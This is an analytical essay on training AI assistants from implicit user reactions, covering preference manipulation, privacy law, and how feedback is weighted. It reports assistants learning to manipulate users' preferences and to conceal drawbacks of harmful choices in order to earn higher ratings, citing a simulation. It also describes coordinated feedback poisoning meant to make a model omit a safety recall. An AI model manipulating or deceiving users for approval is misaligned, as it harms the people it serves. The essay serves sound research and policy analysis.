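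Developers could also give less weight to praise from people who are in a state where they are easily swayed, while keeping their complaints at full weight. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with more vulnerable users. None of these studies tested such a rule. The closest is the filter, which discounts praise based on the answer rather than the user's state of mind. That seems safer, because a distressed person's thanks may be for advice that helped, and discounting it could make a model worse at helping people in distress.

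### Learning a preference or changing it

A user rates an assistant's action by the preferences she has afterwards, which the action may have changed. An assistant can therefore earn her approval by learning what she already wants and acting on it, or by manipulating her into wanting something easier to provide.

Suppose the calendar user rates Monday meetings 7 out of 10 and Friday meetings 3. One assistant books Fridays at first, then switches to Mondays after she complains. A second keeps booking Fridays and mentions each time how productive people are at the end of the week, until she rates Fridays 7 as well. Her approval rises from 3 to 7 in both cases, so training based only on her ratings would reward the two assistants equally. Either assistant could learn its behavior through trial and error, without intending anything.

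Williams and colleagues built a version of this into one of their simulations. Users who were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, asked for advice. If they went ahead, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, since taking up smoking makes few people more satisfied customers. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence from real people, as flattery changed participants' view of a conflict and also raised their ratings. But the two effects could have occurred independently, so the experiments don't show that people gave higher ratings because their views had changed.

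One remedy is to judge the result by the user's original preferences. The second assistant would then score 3 for its Friday meetings, and gain nothing by persuading her. But this would also penalise an assistant that suggested one Friday meeting and let her discover that she liked it. Kanwal and Tran's evidence that people form their preferences partly through use suggests that such discoveries are common.

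A better standard may be reflective endorsement, or whether she would approve of the change after thinking it over, knowing fully how the assistant brought it about. She would probably object if she found out that the claim about productivity was false, but not if she had just tried a Friday and enjoyed it. But a thorough enough change also alters the judgement she reflects with. For example, someone whom a chatbot has convinced that her family is spying on her may be grateful to it for the warning.

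Written limits on the assistant's methods can avoid part of this difficulty because they don't require deciding which preferences are right. A rule could forbid false claims, concealed drawbacks and repeated pressure, whichever day the user ends up preferring. The filter experiments suggest that such a rule would work better against outright falsehoods than against selective emphasis.

Delayed ratings can make this problem worse. Training gives the assistant little credit for slowly changing a user's preferences if she rates an answer immediately, but if she rates it three months later, training also rewards whatever the assistant did in the meantime to make her easier to please. Waiting can therefore reveal that she regrets an email, but it also strengthens the incentive to change her preferences. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps and didn't see significantly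 more harm than with one or two. But training over longer conversations was unstable, so this is weak evidence that the danger is small.

A developer could reduce the incentive by using delayed ratings only to test finished models. It could randomly give some users the new assistant and others the old one, then ask both groups three months later how they feel about Friday meetings. If users of the new assistant liked Friday meetings more, the assistant would probably be changing their preferences as well as learning them. The developer could then tell those users what had happened and ask whether they minded.

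## Who may read these reactions, and whose count?

Asking users afterwards whether they minded a change in their preferences gives them a say only after the assistant has learned from their reactions. To refuse earlier, they would have to know which reactions it was using. Even if everyone consents, a developer who pools reactions has to decide how much each person's reactions should count, because some users react constantly and some people the assistant affects never use it.

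### Feedback that is hard to withhold

The calendar user can choose not to type a complaint, but she can't easily keep herself from frowning, and she has no control over her brain's response when she notices an error. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) reports unpublished work at Synchron, a brain-implant company, in which software detected that a person had made a mistake slightly before the person was aware of it. People can't withhold a reaction they don't yet know they are having, so they can only agree in advance to the sensor and whatever it picks up.

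That agreement is hard to make specific, because decoding keeps improving. In Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025), the Colorado state senator Cathy Kipp asks what companies will be able to read five years from now in the data they collect today. Recordings are also already reused for new purposes. For example, Kim and colleagues trained their simulated arm on EEG from people who had watched a different robot.

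Telling users that an assistant reads their reactions can change how they react. A user who learns that her assistant treats a frown as a complaint may keep a straight face, or frown on purpose to get a better draft. A decoder calibrated on people who had forgotten about the camera would then misread her. But disclosure can also improve the data, since silence can count as approval only if the user knows she can object. Disclosure probably distorts facial expressions most and messages and undo clicks least, since users already write messages and click undo deliberately.

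### Adapting to one user or training a model for everyone

A user who wants her assistant to remember that she dislikes Friday mornings hasn't agreed to help train a model for strangers. If the assistant only adapts to her, she gets the benefit and can have the stored preference deleted. If the developer trains a shared model on her edits, other people benefit, and the model might reproduce details from those edits, such as the price she agreed with a supplier. Withdrawing is also harder, because the developer can leave her data out of the next training run, but removing its influence from a finished model may require retraining.

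Product settings don't always separate remembering a user from training on her conversations. In late 2025, ChatGPT had separate switches for the two, with training on by default. In Google's Gemini, a single activity setting, on by default for adults, covered both training and saved history, so a user who refused training also gave up her saved history. Anthropic asked Claude's users to choose, with the training switch already set to on. It kept conversations for up to five years if they agreed and normally for 30 days if they didn't. Companies revise these settings often, so the current ones may differ.

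OpenAI's terms at the time also allowed it to train on a whole conversation if the user rated an answer in it, even if she had opted out of training. By clicking thumbs-down once, she could therefore share much more than she intended.

### Europe's ban on reading emotions at work

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The unofficial guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* still listed the ban in September 2026, after an amendment that summer.

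The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which covers physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics. The text published by the Council of the European Union gives satisfaction and surprise as examples of emotions. A developer most wants to learn from a user's face whether the user is satisfied, and many error decoders detect something close to surprise.

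The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission reads the ban. Applied to an assistant in an office, its examples suggest the following:

| What the software does | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Infers annoyance from the words of a message | No, because written text is not biometric data |
| Infers annoyance from the way an employee types | Yes |
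| Detects a frown without interpreting it | No |
| Infers from the frown that the employee is unhappy | Yes |
| Infers satisfaction from EEG | Yes |
| Detects a driver's fatigue to prevent accidents | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Infers a customer's anger from her voice | No, because she is not an employee |

The ban therefore doesn't cover training on follow-up messages, and presumably doesn't cover training on edits or undo clicks either. Turning a frown directly into a negative reward, without naming an emotion, would probably still fall under the ban, because the Commission warns against avoiding it by relabelling emotions as attitudes.

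The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, but not general monitoring of stress or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. For example, an employer could monitor the concentration of someone handling dangerous chemicals, but couldn't use the data for anything else, including training a reward model.

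The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and according to a later post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series, it is unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function, as an office assistant would. The post also describes a narrower definition of biometric data in EU data-protection law, which covers only data that can identify a particular person. If courts applied that definition to the ban, much emotion-reading software would fall outside it.

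Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. Anyone deploying it must tell people that they are exposed to it. The high-risk rules will add further duties, but the 2026 amendment postponed them, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

### Logged conversations

The AI Act leaves in force the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers typed text. A chat log that a company can link to a person is personal data. The company needs a legal basis for using the log, must tell that person what it is used for, and generally can't reuse it for an incompatible purpose. They can ask for a copy and, in many cases, have the log deleted or object to its use.

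Instead of asking for consent, a company can claim a legitimate interest in improving its product, if the user's interests don't outweigh it. It can use this claim to try to justify training on users' data by default and letting them opt out. Information about health or political opinions needs a stronger justification, such as explicit consent, and people often mention both to chatbots.

The GDPR can also protect people whom the emotion ban doesn't cover. In a 2022 case described by the Future of Privacy Forum, Budapest Bank had used AI to detect emotions in recorded calls. The Hungarian authority found that this breached the GDPR for both employees and customers, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It also held that employees' interests had to be considered separately because of their subordinate position. An employee may not feel free to refuse if her manager asks her to wear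 a headset.

### Neural data in American states

US states have mostly extended their existing privacy laws to cover brain data. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* lists Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's governor signed a sixth law on 2 September 2026, according to the Governor of Delaware's *Legislative Advisories #57* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

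Vermont's law requires consent and formal assessments and limits the purposes for which companies can use neural data, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). Montana requires express consent for collection, marketing and research use. Its law covers measurements of activity in the nervous system but excludes what software infers from the physical effects of that activity, as Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) reports. Montana's law would therefore cover an EEG recording of a user's irritation but presumably not a video of her frowning, even if the assistant could infer the same reaction from both.

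Two ethicists quoted in Scientific American, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany, criticise laws of this kind for protecting raw recordings but not the conclusions that companies draw by combining them with other data. Delaware's law partly addresses this objection. It treats an inference as sensitive if a company uses it to reveal or identify a sensitive category, such as pregnancy or immigration status, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*. An inference that a user disliked a draft would probably not qualify.

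UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, takes a broader view. Its brochure on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology mentions, alongside neural data, other data that may reveal mental states. UNESCO adopted the Recommendation on 12 November 2025, but it isn't legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*). According to Smedley (2025), UNESCO stresses explicit consent and transparency, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or profile employees, and advises against non-therapeutic use by children and young people.

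Zander, who promotes passive interfaces, shares some of these worries. The Foresight Institute's summary of his interview mentions the risk that social networks will exploit unconscious brain reactions to manipulate people, and his view that regulation alone probably won't prevent it.

### What gives a reaction a claim on everyone's model?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why a developer should defer to the people whose judgements it trains on. They may be applying the developer's own standards to cases it has no time to judge, in which case it can overrule them whenever it disagrees. They may be providing evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have the authority to decide, like a small legislature. Coyne argues that this authority would require them to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer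 would have to agree to be bound by their decisions.

Coyne's argument is about paid annotators, but it also applies to users. People choose whether to use a product and how much, so their pooled reactions are neither the verdict of a representative body nor a reliable poll. Those reactions can still be good evidence about things users are well placed to judge, such as whether the code ran. The calendar user doesn't need to represent anyone else to have the final say over her own Friday mornings.

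### When a frequent minority sets the default

Suppose a developer must choose whether its calendar assistant will, by default, move meetings without asking or ask first. Most heavy users want it to act, while most light users want it to ask. Suppose also that each person's reactions always match her preference. The figures are invented.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
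| People | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Reactions per person each week | 50 | 2 | – |
| People who want it to act without asking | 80 | 270 | 350 (35%) |
| Reactions in favour of acting without asking | 4,000 of 5,000 | 540 of 1,800 | 4,540 of 6,800 (67%) |

A model trained on the pooled reactions would learn to act without asking, although 65% of the users want it to ask. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the heavy users would supply most of that too.

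The developer could count each person equally by dividing the weight of each reaction by the number of reactions that person gave. Support for acting without asking then falls to 35%. Reweighting also makes the data noisier, because a single click now accounts for half of a light user's weight. By a standard formula, the 6,800 reactions become about as informative as 2,200 equally weighted ones. Users who never react are still not counted.

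It is also unclear whether to count people or occasions. If each reaction represents one occasion on which the assistant could have asked, acting without asking suits users on 67% of occasions. Asking suits more people but annoys the heavy users many times a week. We can't tell from the logs whether someone who depends on the assistant all day should have more influence than someone who opens it once a week, because that is a question of fairness.

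Personalisation avoids having to choose whose reactions count by giving each user the behaviour she prefers. But it needs a lasting record of her reactions, which brings back the privacy problem, and it works slowly for light users. A heavy user supplies 50 reactions in a week, but a light user takes almost six months. Until then, light users would mostly get the shared default, so they would have it for the longest time despite having the least influence over it.

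### People who never use the assistant

Personalisation can't help the supplier, who doesn't use the assistant. Suppose that moving a meeting saves a user ten minutes but takes an hour of the supplier's time. If users approve of such moves and nobody records the supplier's lost hour, training makes them more common. The same happens if users approve of emails that mislead their customers or shift blame onto a colleague. Adding users doesn't correct the error, because all the feedback still comes from the people the assistant is acting for.

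The supplier does send an irritated reply, and the assistant could treat it as feedback too, which would give his interests some weight. But he hasn't agreed to any settings and may not know that an AI moved the meeting. To count his reaction, the developer has to analyse the mail of someone who isn't its customer. It could instead survey other people affected by the assistant's actions, with their consent, though that is explicit feedback and takes much more work.

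Fixed limits protect third parties without anyone having to monitor them. A developer could forbid the assistant to deceive anyone on a user's behalf, even if users approve, and could require it to ask before moving a meeting that someone else may have travelled for. Like other rules written in advance, these limits have gaps. They also give the developer more power, since it decides which of its users' wishes to overrule. And they can't settle every trade-off, such as whether to save a user ten minutes when doing so takes up an hour of a supplier's time.

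### Training a shared model on purpose

Users who know their reactions train a shared model can try to steer it. Rare topics are the easiest target because few other people react to them. Suppose 30 ordinary users a week ask about a little-known company. The chatbot correctly tells them about a safety recall, and 24 of them approve. Twenty organised accounts then ask the same question three times each and complain every time. Approval falls from 80% to 27% (24 of 90 reactions), and training on these reactions could teach the model to leave out the recall.

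Counting each account once raises approval to only 48%, so a majority still rejects the true answer, and the organisers could open more accounts. Checking that each account belongs to a different person would make this harder, but users would have to give up their anonymity. Requiring evidence that takes more work to produce, such as code that stays in a working project, would deter some attackers but also exclude many honest users. Frequent retraining adds to the danger because a developer that releases a new model every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, has less time to notice a sudden burst of complaints.

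Some organised feedback is legitimate. Blind users might agree to reject every answer that their screen readers can't handle, because they are too few to be noticed otherwise. In the logs, their campaign could look much like the attack on the recall notice, so a developer that ignored all coordinated reactions, or counted them all, would treat the two alike. It would do better to treat the complaints as evidence and check them, by looking up whether the recall happened and running the answers through a screen reader.
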